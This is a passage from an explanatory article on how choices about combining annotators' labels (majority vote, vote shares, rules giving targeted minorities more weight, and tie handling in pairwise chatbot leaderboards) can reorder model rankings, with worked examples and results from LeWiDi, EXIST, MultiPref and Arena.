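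Some systems ranked very differently by F1 and by cross-entropy. On ArMIS, Sana and Lon-eå had the highest F1 (84.75) but tied for 14th by cross-entropy. Their scores are identical on both measures, so they may be one system entered twice. Their cross-entropy of 0.666 is barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by always answering 50–50. On HS-Brexit, UMUTeam ranked ninth by F1 and 17th by cross-entropy.

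The organisers attribute the differences to cross-entropy representing disagreement better, and they note that UMUTeam had not used disagreement in training. They also broke down the results of the 14 best submissions by how much annotators agreed on each item. On the most divided items, where each label had roughly 40% to 60% of the votes, the systems' single answers were wrong 46% of the time. F1 and cross-entropy were weakly correlated on low-agreement items and moderately correlated on the rest.

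This supports their view that majority labels are a poor standard for items that divide annotators. So does later annotation of the MD-Agreement test set, which traced over 65% of disagreements to subjective judgement and less than 1% to sloppiness. But neither result shows that the soft labels caused the changes in rank, because the metric changed at the same time.

Overconfidence is another possible explanation. On MD-Agreement, the team babysong had a slightly higher F1 than CICL_DMS (79.3 against 78.9) but a much worse cross-entropy (2.665 against 0.531). Babysong's cross-entropy is almost four times what a system would get by always answering 50–50, which is possible only if it gave very low probabilities to labels that many annotators chose. UMUTeam also did worse than 50–50 on this dataset (0.729), despite an F1 of 80.9. Babysong and UMUTeam could both pick the majority's label reasonably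 often, so the change of metric alone could have lowered their rankings.

### Separating the labels from the metric

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the metric, a researcher would need to score the models against both kinds of label, using both kinds of metric on each.

The ten-item example shows why. Suppose model A always gives 70% probability to its chosen answer, while B always gives 99%.

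| Reference | Accuracy or expected agreement (higher is better) | Average cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | A leads, 8 to 7 | A leads, 0.53 to 1.39 |
| Vote shares | B leads, 7.4 to 6.0 | A leads, 0.70 to 1.20 |

Changing from hard to soft labels puts B ahead of A when the score depends only on the models' answers. When the score also reflects confidence, B's overconfidence puts A back in the lead. A typical pair of hard and soft leaderboards would show only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where A leads in both, so readers would see neither reversal.

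If both models had the same confidence c on every item, the confound would disappear. On a deciding item, the model with the majority's label would have the lower cross-entropy, by

(2p − 1) × log(c / (1 − c))

The second factor is the same for every item, so the items keep the margin weights they have under expected agreement. Cross-entropy against vote shares would then rank the two models as expected agreement does. With both at 70%, B would lead with a cross-entropy of 0.58, against 0.70 for the other model.

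A test that isolates the effect of the labels would keep the models' outputs, the items and the metric fixed. For single answers, it would compare majority accuracy with expected agreement. If the models output probabilities, it would calculate cross-entropy against the majority label and again against the vote shares. Competition organisers could do both with the submissions they already have.

Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) use a similar design in *SCRum-9*, but with a different kind of reference. They collected 7,516 replies to tweets containing rumours, in nine languages, and asked annotators whether each reply confirmed, rejected, questioned or only commented on the rumour. Annotators who were unsure also gave a second choice. Li and colleagues scored five models on three metrics against the majority's first choice, then scored them again on the same metrics while also accepting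 the majority's second choice.

| Model | Macro F1, first choice | Macro F1, first or second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.527 | 0.626 |
| The researchers' own model | 0.474 | 0.570 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.415 | 0.505 |
| XLM-R | 0.385 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.372 | 0.461 |

Every score rose, and the order of the five models stayed the same on all three metrics. On the metric that gives more weight to confirming and rejecting replies, Gemma2-9B's lead over the researchers' model grew from 0.002 to 0.052. Accepting a second answer is more lenient than scoring against a split, so this is weak evidence about soft labels. It does show that a more lenient reference can raise every score without changing the order, at least with only five models.

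The SCRum-9 team also built five kinds of soft label but did not score models against them, partly because they knew of no accepted way to prompt a language model for a distribution over labels. Expected agreement avoids this problem because it needs only the model's answer.

### LeWiDi-2025: vote shares and individual annotators

The LeWiDi competition had dropped both cross-entropy and the majority-label ranking by its third edition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes two leaderboards used instead. Task A scored predicted vote shares, and Task B scored predictions of each annotator's label.

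The organisers replaced cross-entropy because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively. The 2023 organisers had already pointed out that its lowest possible score depends on how divided the annotators are, so scores from different datasets are not comparable, and that it can penalise errors of the same size differently. The new edition used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale. If every annotator rates a pair of questions 5 on a scale from −5 to 5, a model that puts all its probability on 4 has a distance of 1, and one that puts it all on −5 has a distance of 10. Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

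Task B is a more flexible version of expected agreement. If a system gave the same answer for every annotator on a two-label item, its error rate would be one minus its expected agreement on that item. A system that predicts from each annotator's habits can lower its error rate by giving different answers for different annotators.

The organisers found the two leaderboards "largely similar". Tau values calculated from their tables, without the baselines, support that for three of the four datasets:

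| Dataset | Task | Systems in both | Tau between Task A and Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | Rating sarcasm from 1 to 6 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Par | Rating paraphrases from −5 to 5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| VEN | Whether one sentence follows from another | 7 | 0.71 |
| MP | Irony in nine languages | 8 | 0.56 |

On MP, the BoN Appetit team's system predicted vote shares better than a baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution (0.466 against 0.518, where lower is better). But it was wrong about individual annotators' labels 41% of the time, compared with 32% for always giving the most frequent label. A system can therefore estimate how divided annotators are without reliably predicting which label each one will choose.

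The top three systems overall predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined the predictions into vote shares, which helps explain why the two leaderboards agree as much as they do. Matching the training method to the metric also seems to have helped. PromotionGo, which entered only the vote-share task on MP, trained its system to minimise the same kind of absolute error that Manhattan distance measures, and tied for first.

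### EXIST: changing only the metric

EXIST, a yearly competition in detecting sexism on social media, still publishes hard and soft leaderboards. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2025) reports the results for tweets that six people each labelled as sexist or not. A hard label requires more than three votes, so the hard evaluation excludes tweets that split three to three. The two leaderboards therefore differ in their items as well as their labels.

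Both use versions of a metric called the Information Contrast Measure (ICM). It gives more credit for matching labels that are rare in the reference. The soft version, ICM-Soft, applies the same idea to levels of agreement. If a share v of annotators chose a label, its information content is

IC(v) = −log₂(share of items where the label's vote share is at least v)

Plaza and colleagues estimate that share from a fitted normal curve. For one label on its own, the score is twice the smaller of two information contents (the model's and the annotators') minus the larger. Overstating a label's support lowers the score, but the penalty is bounded, unlike in cross-entropy.

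Sixty-two runs have the same name on both leaderboards, though a shared name does not guarantee that the same model produced both sets of answers. Ranking only those runs gives a tau of 0.69 between the hard and soft orders, with 289 of 1,891 pairs reversed. Comparing the published ranks would exaggerate the differences, because more than twice as many runs entered the hard evaluation, and the teams behind its top seven runs did not enter the soft one. For example, GrootWatch_1 won the soft evaluation and came 16th in the hard one, but it came fifth in the hard order when only the shared runs were ranked.

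The soft leaderboard also lists cross-entropy, so it can be compared with ICM-Soft on the same runs, tweets and soft labels. Across all 65 soft runs, tau between the two metrics is only 0.26, with 766 of 2,080 pairs reversed. On this task, they disagreed far more than the hard and soft versions of ICM did.

The run UMUTeam_2 came 11th of 158 in the hard evaluation and 41st of 65 by ICM-Soft, yet it had the sixth-best cross-entropy. Its cross-entropy suggests that it predicted both majority labels and disagreement well, although the two official leaderboards alone might suggest that it predicted disagreement badly.

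Some of the disagreement between the metrics comes from faulty output. Two runs from the Cyberpuffs team have a lower cross-entropy (0.517 and 0.495) than the annotators' own vote shares (0.547). That is impossible if a model's probabilities add up to one, so the probabilities in those runs cannot have done so. Without them, tau rises to 0.32, which is still far below 0.69.

A single team's runs can also rank in opposite orders on the official soft and hard leaderboards. On the next task, which asked why the author had written a sexist tweet, GrootWatch's three runs finished in the order 1, 2, 3 on the soft leaderboard and 3, 2, 1 on the hard one, though the gaps between them were small on both.

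The 2026 edition covered only memes and videos. EXIST 2026's *Why EXIST?* counts 783 hard-label and 523 soft-label runs from 122 teams. The cut-off for the hard reference varies by task. A meme counts as sexist with more than three votes, but a particular category of sexism needs only two. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of a system entered in all three meme tasks. The team produced its hard answers by applying a cut-off of 0.5 to the probabilities from the same models, so here the two leaderboards do compare the same systems.

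| Task | Run | Soft rank | Hard rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the meme sexist? | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| What was the author's intention? | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Which categories of sexism apply? | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Every run ranked lower on the hard leaderboard. Fasulo and colleagues had designed the system to predict vote shares and did not tune the cut-off for hard answers. The untuned cut-off probably hurt most on the last task, where two votes were enough to include a category in the reference answer. A model could correctly predict that a third of annotators would choose a category, but lose credit for answering "no" because a third is below 0.5. The larger number of hard-label entries may also have lowered the ranks.

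Among the three runs, two of the nine pairs changed order, one on intention (runs 1 and 3) and one on categories (runs 2 and 3). Runs 1 and 2 were the same model trained from different random starting points. On both tasks, their ICM-Soft scores differed by at least three times as much as those of the pair that swapped, so chance in training could easily have produced either reversal.

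## Rules that give minority annotators more weight

Under majority vote, a small group of annotators determines the label only when enough other annotators agree with them. Some researchers want to give such a group more weight, especially when the comment being labeled attacks that group.

### Four rules and one comment

Suppose ten people label a comment that insults immigrants. Two of the ten are immigrants, and both call it offensive. Only one of the other eight does, so majority vote labels the comment not offensive by seven votes to three. Four other rules could replace majority vote:

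- Low quota: the comment is offensive if at least k people say so, where k is smaller than a majority.
- Equal weight per group: the comment is offensive if (v₁ + … + v_G)/G > ½, where G is the number of groups and each v is the share of one group that votes "offensive".
- Extra weight for the targeted group: the comment is offensive if (wt + o)/(wT + O) > ½. Here t of the T targeted annotators and o of the O others vote "offensive", and each targeted annotator's vote counts w times.
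- Worst-group ranking: each group keeps its own reference labels, and a model's score is min(A₁, …, A_G), where each A is its accuracy on one group's labels.

| Rule | Calculation | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3/10 = 0.30 | Not offensive |
| Low quota, k = 2 | 3 ≥ 2 | Offensive |
| Equal weight per group | (2/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.56 | Offensive |
| Extra weight, w = 2 | (4 + 1)/(4 + 8) = 0.42 | Not offensive |
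| Extra weight, w = 5 | (10 + 1)/(10 + 8) = 0.61 | Offensive |
| Separate labels per group | 2/2 and 1/8 | Offensive for the immigrants, not offensive for the others |

The label changes only if each immigrant's vote counts more than three times. Giving the groups equal total weight means setting w to 4 here, because the larger group has four times as many people.

Worst-group ranking requires many comments, because on this single comment every model agrees with one group and disagrees with the other. The table below shows how often each of two hypothetical models agrees with the annotators over a whole test set.

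| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the eight others | 90% | 84% |
| Agreement with the two immigrants | 70% | 80% |
| Average over all ten people | 86% | 83.2% |
| Average of the two groups | 80% | 82% |
| Worst group | 70% | 80% |

Model A leads when each person counts equally, and B leads under both group rules.

Worst-group ranking doesn't always favour the smaller group, because it ranks each model by its score for the group it serves worst, which may be the larger one. If two groups' labels differ on a share d of the comments, no model's worst-group score can exceed 1 − d/2, and a model reaches that limit only by matching each group's labels on half of the disputed comments.

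### HS-Brexit: when the groups split completely

HS-Brexit, a dataset in the 2023 LeWiDi competition, has the two groups of annotators that these rules require. Akhtar, Basile and Patti built it in *Whose Opinions Matter?* (2021) because they wanted people targeted by hate speech to help label hate speech. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people labelled every tweet.

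All six annotators agreed on 69% of the tweets. On some of the rest, the two groups split completely, and Leonardelli and colleagues report that in every such case it was the immigrants who labeled the tweet hateful. Many of these tweets contained loaded hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists. If random slips had caused the splits, some should have gone the other way. But with three people in each group, the pattern can't show how Muslim immigrants in general would label the tweets.

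When all three immigrants disagreed with all three members of the control group, the vote was tied, and the competition organisers broke ties at random. On average, half of these tweets therefore received the label that the immigrants had rejected, and half received the label that the control group had rejected. Random tie-breaking can also affect a ranking. If two models disagree on k tied tweets, it typically shifts the lead between them by about √k tweets, or four tweets when k is 16.

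Giving each group equal weight would still produce a tie, because the groups are the same size. A quota of three or fewer would label the tweets as hate, and so would any extra weight for the immigrants.

### Taking the least popular label

A cruder rule picks the label that the fewest annotators chose. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, compared it with majority vote on two sexism datasets. They used 5,700 posts from *Call me sexist, but...*, with five votes each, and 20,000 posts from EDOS, with three votes each. For EDOS, they also tested a third rule, which uses the official labels settled by experts.

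| Dataset | Majority vote | Expert | Least popular label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Call me sexist, but...*: share labelled sexist | 31.5% | – | 34.3% |
| EDOS: share labelled sexist | 24.4% | 24.3% | 27.9% |

In the first row, the share of posts labeled sexist rises by only 2.9 points, but the rule reversed the labels of 34% of the posts in *Call me sexist, but...*, because the annotators were unanimous on only 66%. About 18% of posts must have changed to "sexist" and 16% to "not sexist". If four of five people call a post sexist, the rule labels it "not sexist", so it doesn't protect people who are more sensitive to sexism. Pandya and colleagues make no claims about who the outvoted annotators were.

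EDOS also sorts sexist posts into 11 finer classes. Pandya and colleagues singled out five that annotators often overlook, such as backhanded compliments and support for mistreating individual women. These five classes made up 26% of labels under the least-popular rule, 11% under majority vote and 12% of the expert's labels. The size of the shift is uncertain because the paper's breakdown of the test data shows smaller changes. For example, condescending explanations rise from 3.3% to 4.1% in that breakdown, but from 0.9% to 4.6% in the main comparison.

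The rule had a larger effect on trained models. Pandya and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each version of the labels. In *Call me sexist, but...*, switching from the majority labels to the least popular ones changed the share of training posts labeled sexist by under three points. But RoBERTa classified 28% of posts as sexist after training on the majority labels and 49% after training on the least popular ones. BERT's share rose by 10 or 12 points (the paper's figures don't quite match).

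BERT and RoBERTa also changed places in three of the four comparisons:

| Task | BERT, majority | RoBERTa, majority | BERT, least popular | RoBERTa, least popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Call me sexist, but...* | 82.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| EDOS, sexist or not | 79.9 | 80.1 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| EDOS, 4 classes | 46.8 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 37.2 |
| EDOS, 11 classes | 27.7 | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 |

These F1 scores are weak evidence of a rank reversal. The researchers retrained both models for each rule, so the models changed along with the reference labels. In the three comparisons where the order changed, the two models' scores differed by less than the standard deviation across the five training runs.

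### Predicting what a targeted group would say

Most researchers studying minority views have tried to build better classifiers rather than re-rank existing ones. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, made separate reference labels for each group of annotators and trained a classifier on each set. They combined the classifiers into an "inclusive" one, which caught noticeably more of the hate speech.

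*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person deploying a classifier decide whose judgement it should follow. The user sets how many jurors come from each group, for example six women and six men. A model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. The system then draws many juries with the chosen composition, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

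The division of jury seats can depend on the subject. In one of the paper's examples, four of 12 seats go to the group that a news story concerns. With that jury, the two immigrants in the example above would have a third of the weight, the same share as when w = 2, and the comment would still count as not offensive. They would need six seats to change the result.

Eighteen online moderators designed juries with 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. The second figure is so high partly because the dataset had few non-binary annotators. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

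A benchmark maker could take reference labels from such juries, but models would then be scored against predicted votes. On a five-point scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average. That is much better than a conventional classifier's 1.05, but still large enough to put mistakes in the reference labels.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) removed the need for someone to choose the jury. One model predicts which group a text targets, and a second predicts how annotators from that group would rate it, using each annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey about their experience online. Compared with a model given only the text, the second model cut the average error in predicting individual ratings by 22% (from 0.88 to 0.69) and the error in predicting how much annotators would differ by 33%.

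The error in predicting a targeted group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The text-only model had a much lower error, 0.49, when predicting the average of all annotators. Targeted groups' averages were probably harder to predict because they came from fewer people, rather than because the model was worse at predicting those groups' ratings. Its error on individual ratings was almost the same for targeted groups (0.89) as for all annotators (0.88).

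Later work has questioned how useful demographic details are. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) builds demographic groups into the structure of its model, but cites an earlier experiment in which a language model did not improve when given descriptions of the annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with each other. Its models outperformed both models trained on majority labels and models that treated every annotator separately.

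### Do model rankings change?

No known study ranks several fixed models under both one of these group rules and majority vote. Most of the evidence is about labels and training, so any effect on rankings is largely inferred. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) comes close by comparing models that predict each annotator's labels with a simpler model that sees only the text. The simpler model is sometimes best when scored against majority labels.

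*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. They also published how often seven models agreed with each annotator, so the models can be ranked by their agreement with the annotator they match least. The last two columns below are taken or calculated from those figures for the 465 Moroccan test comments.

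| Model | F1 on majority labels | Average agreement | Agreement with worst-matched annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.837 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| AraBERT | 0.776 | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| MARBERT | 0.743 | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| Atlas-Chat | 0.742 | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| ALLaM | 0.712 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| Fanar | 0.675 | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| Jais-2 | 0.622 | 61.1% | 59.8% |

The first two columns give the same order. In the third, AraBERT replaces GPT-5.6 Terra in first place, and Jais-2 moves above Fanar. These two reversals, out of 21 pairs, give a Kendall's tau of 0.81. Switching from average to worst agreement also reverses two pairs on the Saudi comments and none on the Egyptian ones.

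AraBERT's lead of 2.2 points is about ten comments, so it could easily be chance. The ranking also uses single annotators, and one person's labeling habits represent a group's view poorly.

GPT-5.6 Terra loses its lead because of the annotator who called the fewest comments sexist, 35% compared with 53% and 54% for the other two. GPT-5.6 Terra flags more comments than the majority does, so it agrees with this annotator least. A low quota would probably extend its lead instead. Across the test sets, it flagged between 51% and 59% of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist, and those flags would become correct if one vote were enough to label a comment sexist. Two rules that both give dissenters more influence could therefore have opposite effects on the gap between the same two models.

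Some excess flags would still be wrong. Bazaid and Zubiaga found 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and AraBERT and MARBERT did not. All three annotators had labelled 23 of them not sexist, so no quota would make those 23 flags correct.

Worst-group rankings also depend on whether all models do worst on the same group. If they do, the ranking is the same as the ranking on that group's labels. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that on one dataset, the groups whose labels were closest to a model's varied by model. Different labels can still produce the same ranking. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), crowd workers and experts favoured opposite winners in 29.8% of comparisons but ranked six models identically.

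### Arguments for and against

The main argument for these rules is that majority vote lets other annotators outvote the people best placed to judge. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group are usually good judges of whether a statement harms the group, because they bear the harm and have relevant experience. In the ten-person example, the two immigrants can't win under majority vote unless four of the others join them. The argument is weaker for tasks where experience of being targeted isn't relevant, and Fleisig and colleagues accept that only some dissenters are better informed than the majority.

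Critics can reply that giving dissent more weight produces more false alarms, and the increase can be steep when the quota is low. If each of ten people wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, independently of the others, a quota of one flags 40% of them and a quota of two flags 9%. With three annotators, a quota of one flags only 14%, so the effect of a quota depends on how many people labelled the item. On the comments in Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, a quota of one would raise the share labelled sexist from 42% to 58%.

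Whether the extra flags are a problem depends on what the benchmark is for. Pandya and colleagues contrast a livestream whose owner tolerates no sexism with a large platform that might want most users to agree before it acts. A benchmark for the livestream's filter could reasonably use a low quota, and raising that quota slightly would remove many of the accidental flags.

Careless or malicious votes are a related problem. Under a quota of one, a single annotator who clicks "offensive" on everything decides every label. Such votes have less effect under group weights, but the result still relies on few people. With equal group weights in the ten-person example, each immigrant has a quarter of the total weight, and the result is about as noisy as a plain vote among 6.4 people. Pandya and colleagues judged 69% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 76% in the other to be valid differences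 of opinion, which leaves a substantial minority that were noise.

Benchmark makers can screen out much of this noise before they combine the votes. Bazaid and Zubiaga planted 450 comments with clear answers, and every annotator got at least 95% of them right. The rate at which these annotators saw sexism still ranged from 32% to 55%, so inattention is unlikely to explain the gap. Filtering with Dawid–Skene is riskier because it can treat a small group's consistent dissent as error.

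Weighting annotators by group also assumes that members of a group think alike. In Fleisig and colleagues' tests, a model given only an annotator's race predicted individual ratings no better than one given no information about the annotator, and giving it only gender made the predictions worse. An annotator's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem was about as informative as race. They warn against treating a group as uniform, and against using predicted opinions instead of recruiting more of its members.

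One approach is to model individual annotators, as jury learning does, and report how much the members of each group disagree. Another is to infer the groups from the votes. Akhtar and colleagues developed a polarisation index for datasets with no information about the annotators, and search for the division of annotators that maximises it. This search will find a most-polarised division even among people who differ only by chance, so the resulting groups need to be checked on new items.

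Finally, a formula can hide a value judgement, because someone has to decide which groups count, which one a comment targets and how large w should be. Identifying the target is itself difficult, and Fleisig and colleagues' model named exactly the right groups for only 58 of 100 texts. Privacy limits what annotators can be asked, although three questions (on race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem) worked about as well as the full set of demographic details.

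Majority vote also involves a value judgement, since it sets w to 1 and leaves each group's influence to whoever recruited the annotators. If five of the ten annotators had been immigrants, and both groups had voted at the same rates, "offensive" would have received between five and six votes on average instead of three. Bachmann and colleagues argue for setting group weights democratically, for example through a citizens' council with expert advice.

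A benchmark maker can also publish the weight at which the ranking of the leading models changes. For the hypothetical models A and B, B has higher average agreement when each immigrant's vote is given a weight above 2.4, so readers who would choose a smaller weight can still prefer A.

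## Leaderboards built from pairwise preferences

Many chatbot leaderboards have no reference labels. People see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and each model's rank depends on how often it wins. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Aggregation rules still matter because someone has to decide how to count ties and how to handle several people's votes on the same pair of answers.

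### From votes to a ranking

The simplest score is a win rate. A model earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over its comparisons. Win rates are unfair if some models face stronger opponents, so large leaderboards usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates one score per model and allows for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, the chance that model i beats model j is

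P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400))

where s is a model's score. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Arena's top model led the next by seven points, which means winning 51% of the time.

When several people vote on the same pair of answers, a benchmark maker can record one win for the majority's choice or count every vote separately. Counting every vote preserves the size of each majority, so the two methods can rank models differently, just as majority accuracy and expected agreement can. This choice rarely arises on Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions.

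Ties affect every leaderboard that allows them. Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each model and suggested dropping ties as an alternative, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. If a leaderboard has only two models, the one with more wins leads either way. With a third model, the order can change. Suppose A and B never meet, but each faces C 100 times:

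| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 86% |
| Model B | 78 | 0 | 22 | 78% | 78% |

Model B can lead model A when ties count as half a win, yet trail it when ties are dropped. Dropping ties helps models that often tie with weaker opponents and hurts models that often tie with stronger ones.

### Experts and crowd workers

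In *Whose Gold?*, Anik Jha tested whether a model ranking depends on who judges the answers. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Jha also used 292 comparisons from MT-Bench that both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged. For each group of annotators, Jha took the majority choice on every comparison and ranked the models by average credit.

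When two annotators disagree, there is no majority, and MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons. Jha's main analysis therefore avoided the need for a tie-breaking rule by keeping only the comparisons on which each group was unanimous.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Experts and crowd workers | Authors and recruited experts |
| Unanimous comparisons | 2,885 | 246 |
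| Groups chose different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Kendall's tau between the two rankings | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The true rates of disagreement are probably higher, because unanimous comparisons tend to be easier. But no model changed rank on either dataset, since reversals in favour of one model largely cancelled those in favour of another. (Dawid–Skene had also left MT-Bench's order unchanged.)

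Before running the analysis, Jha committed to reporting a null result, without adding models in search of a reversal, if tau and the lower end of its confidence interval both exceeded 0.9. Tau exceeded 0.9 for both datasets, but the lower ends of the intervals were 0.867 for MultiPref (one swapped pair) and 0.733 for MT-Bench (two swapped pairs), so neither dataset fully met the standard.

The choice of annotators also matters when researchers test an automated judge (a language model that votes in place of people) by how often it agrees with humans. Jha tested three judges on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only comparisons on which the judge gave the same verdict both times.

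| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Verdicts reversed when answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed significantly more with the crowd workers. When Jha included the inconsistent verdicts, the gaps in agreement were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero. An earlier run of Qwen3.6-27B on half as many comparisons also showed no significant gap. Jha suggests that the judges may have absorbed crowd workers' preferences from their training data, but has not tested this. The output format had a much larger effect. When Jha changed only the format, one judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts on 47.2% of 500 comparisons.

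### Changing the tie-breaking rule

Jha also ranked the models on all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, which required a rule for when the two annotators in a group disagreed. Under "A over B over Tie", whichever of their two labels comes first in that order wins. A and B are the positions of the two answers, and any of the six models could appear in either position.

| Rule | Opposite winners | Tau between expert and crowd rankings | Models displaced |
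|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over Tie (Jha's original rule) | 29.8% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 9.2% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| Any disagreement counts as a tie | 2.5% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| B over Tie over A | 9.4% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| A over Tie over B | 16.8% | 0.47 | 4 of 6 |

The expert and crowd rankings agreed under four of the five conventions, although one of those four drops every disputed comparison instead of breaking ties. Under the fifth, "A over Tie over B", the two rankings disagreed on the order of four of the 15 pairs of models.

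Each tau compares the experts' ranking with the crowd workers' ranking under the same rule, but the last row is still evidence that changing the rule can reorder models. The two rankings were identical under the original rule and differed when only the tie-breaking rule changed, so that change must have reordered at least one of them. The values of 1.00 are weaker evidence of stability, because both groups' rankings could have changed in the same way from one rule to the next.

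Jha attributes the exception to a skew in the votes, which favoured answer B by 1.78 to 1. The original rule and "A over Tie over B" differ only when one annotator chose B and the other called a tie. The original rule gives B the win, while "A over Tie over B" records a tie. Because votes for B were common, switching to "A over Tie over B" probably removed many wins. The mirror-image rule, "B over Tie over A", makes the same change to votes for A, which were rarer.

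The skew alone probably doesn't explain the reordering. If every model had appeared equally often in each position, the lost wins would have been spread across all six models. Some models may have appeared as answer B more often than others, or the models may have been so close that minor differences reordered them.

### What larger leaderboards would show

Few swaps in rank are possible among six models, so Jha estimated what would happen with more models. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gap between two models changes by the difference between their shifts, which has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Under the normal approximation used earlier for label flips, the closest pair on the MultiPref leaderboard, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping. The chance falls to 5% at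 a gap of 4.3 points.

Jha then imagined more models spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

The third column applies the same approximation to each gap. The last column is one minus the product of the chances that each pair keeps its order.

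These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced and that their shifts are independent and normally distributed. Even spacing is clearly wrong for MultiPref, where the gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The chance of any change in the leaderboard can't be only 28% when one pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping. With the real gaps, the same calculation puts the chance of any change at about 60%.

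Jha trusts the extrapolation partly because resampling the real comparisons also displaced a model 28% of the time. But the resampling used the real gaps, so the match looks like a coincidence. The exact figures for 10 and 20 models are therefore doubtful, though crowding does make swaps more likely.

The 2.6-point shift also comes from changing who votes rather than how a benchmark maker combines votes. Someone who had both groups' votes could treat the switch as an extreme weighting rule that gives one group no weight. A milder change, such as replacing majority vote with Dawid–Skene, might move win rates much less.

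### Arena with and without ties

Arena allows a more direct test on a large leaderboard because it publishes a ranking that excludes tied votes alongside its overall ranking. Excluding ties removes about a quarter of the leading models' votes and widens the gap between first and 300th place from 238 points to 337. The rank changes below come from matching the models in the two tables by developer, price and number of votes.

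| | Top 25 | Top 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that changed rank | 10 | 28 |
| Largest move | 2 places | 10 places |
| Pairs in opposite orders | 6 of 300 | 55 of 1,176 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The top eight models stayed in the same order. The largest moves were among the models ranked 33rd to 46th in the overall ranking, which were within three points of each other. A Google model rose from 46th to 36th, and a model from the Chinese company Z.ai fell from 36th to 45th.

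Jha's prediction that at least one model would move on a large leaderboard therefore holds here too, but that is little evidence of how much the ranking changed. Arena also reports a rank spread, the range of ranks consistent with every model's confidence interval. The Google model's spread in the overall ranking ran from 28th to 58th, so readers already had reason not to rely on its exact place.

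Arena's top 15 models were also close together, within 34 rating points on 22 November. Neighbours were 2.4 points apart on average, equivalent to about 0.35 percentage points of win rate. If changing the voters shifted Arena win rates as much as it did on MultiPref, a typical pair of neighbours would have about a 45% chance of swapping places. Dropping ties had a much smaller effect than changing the voters.

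### What a tie means

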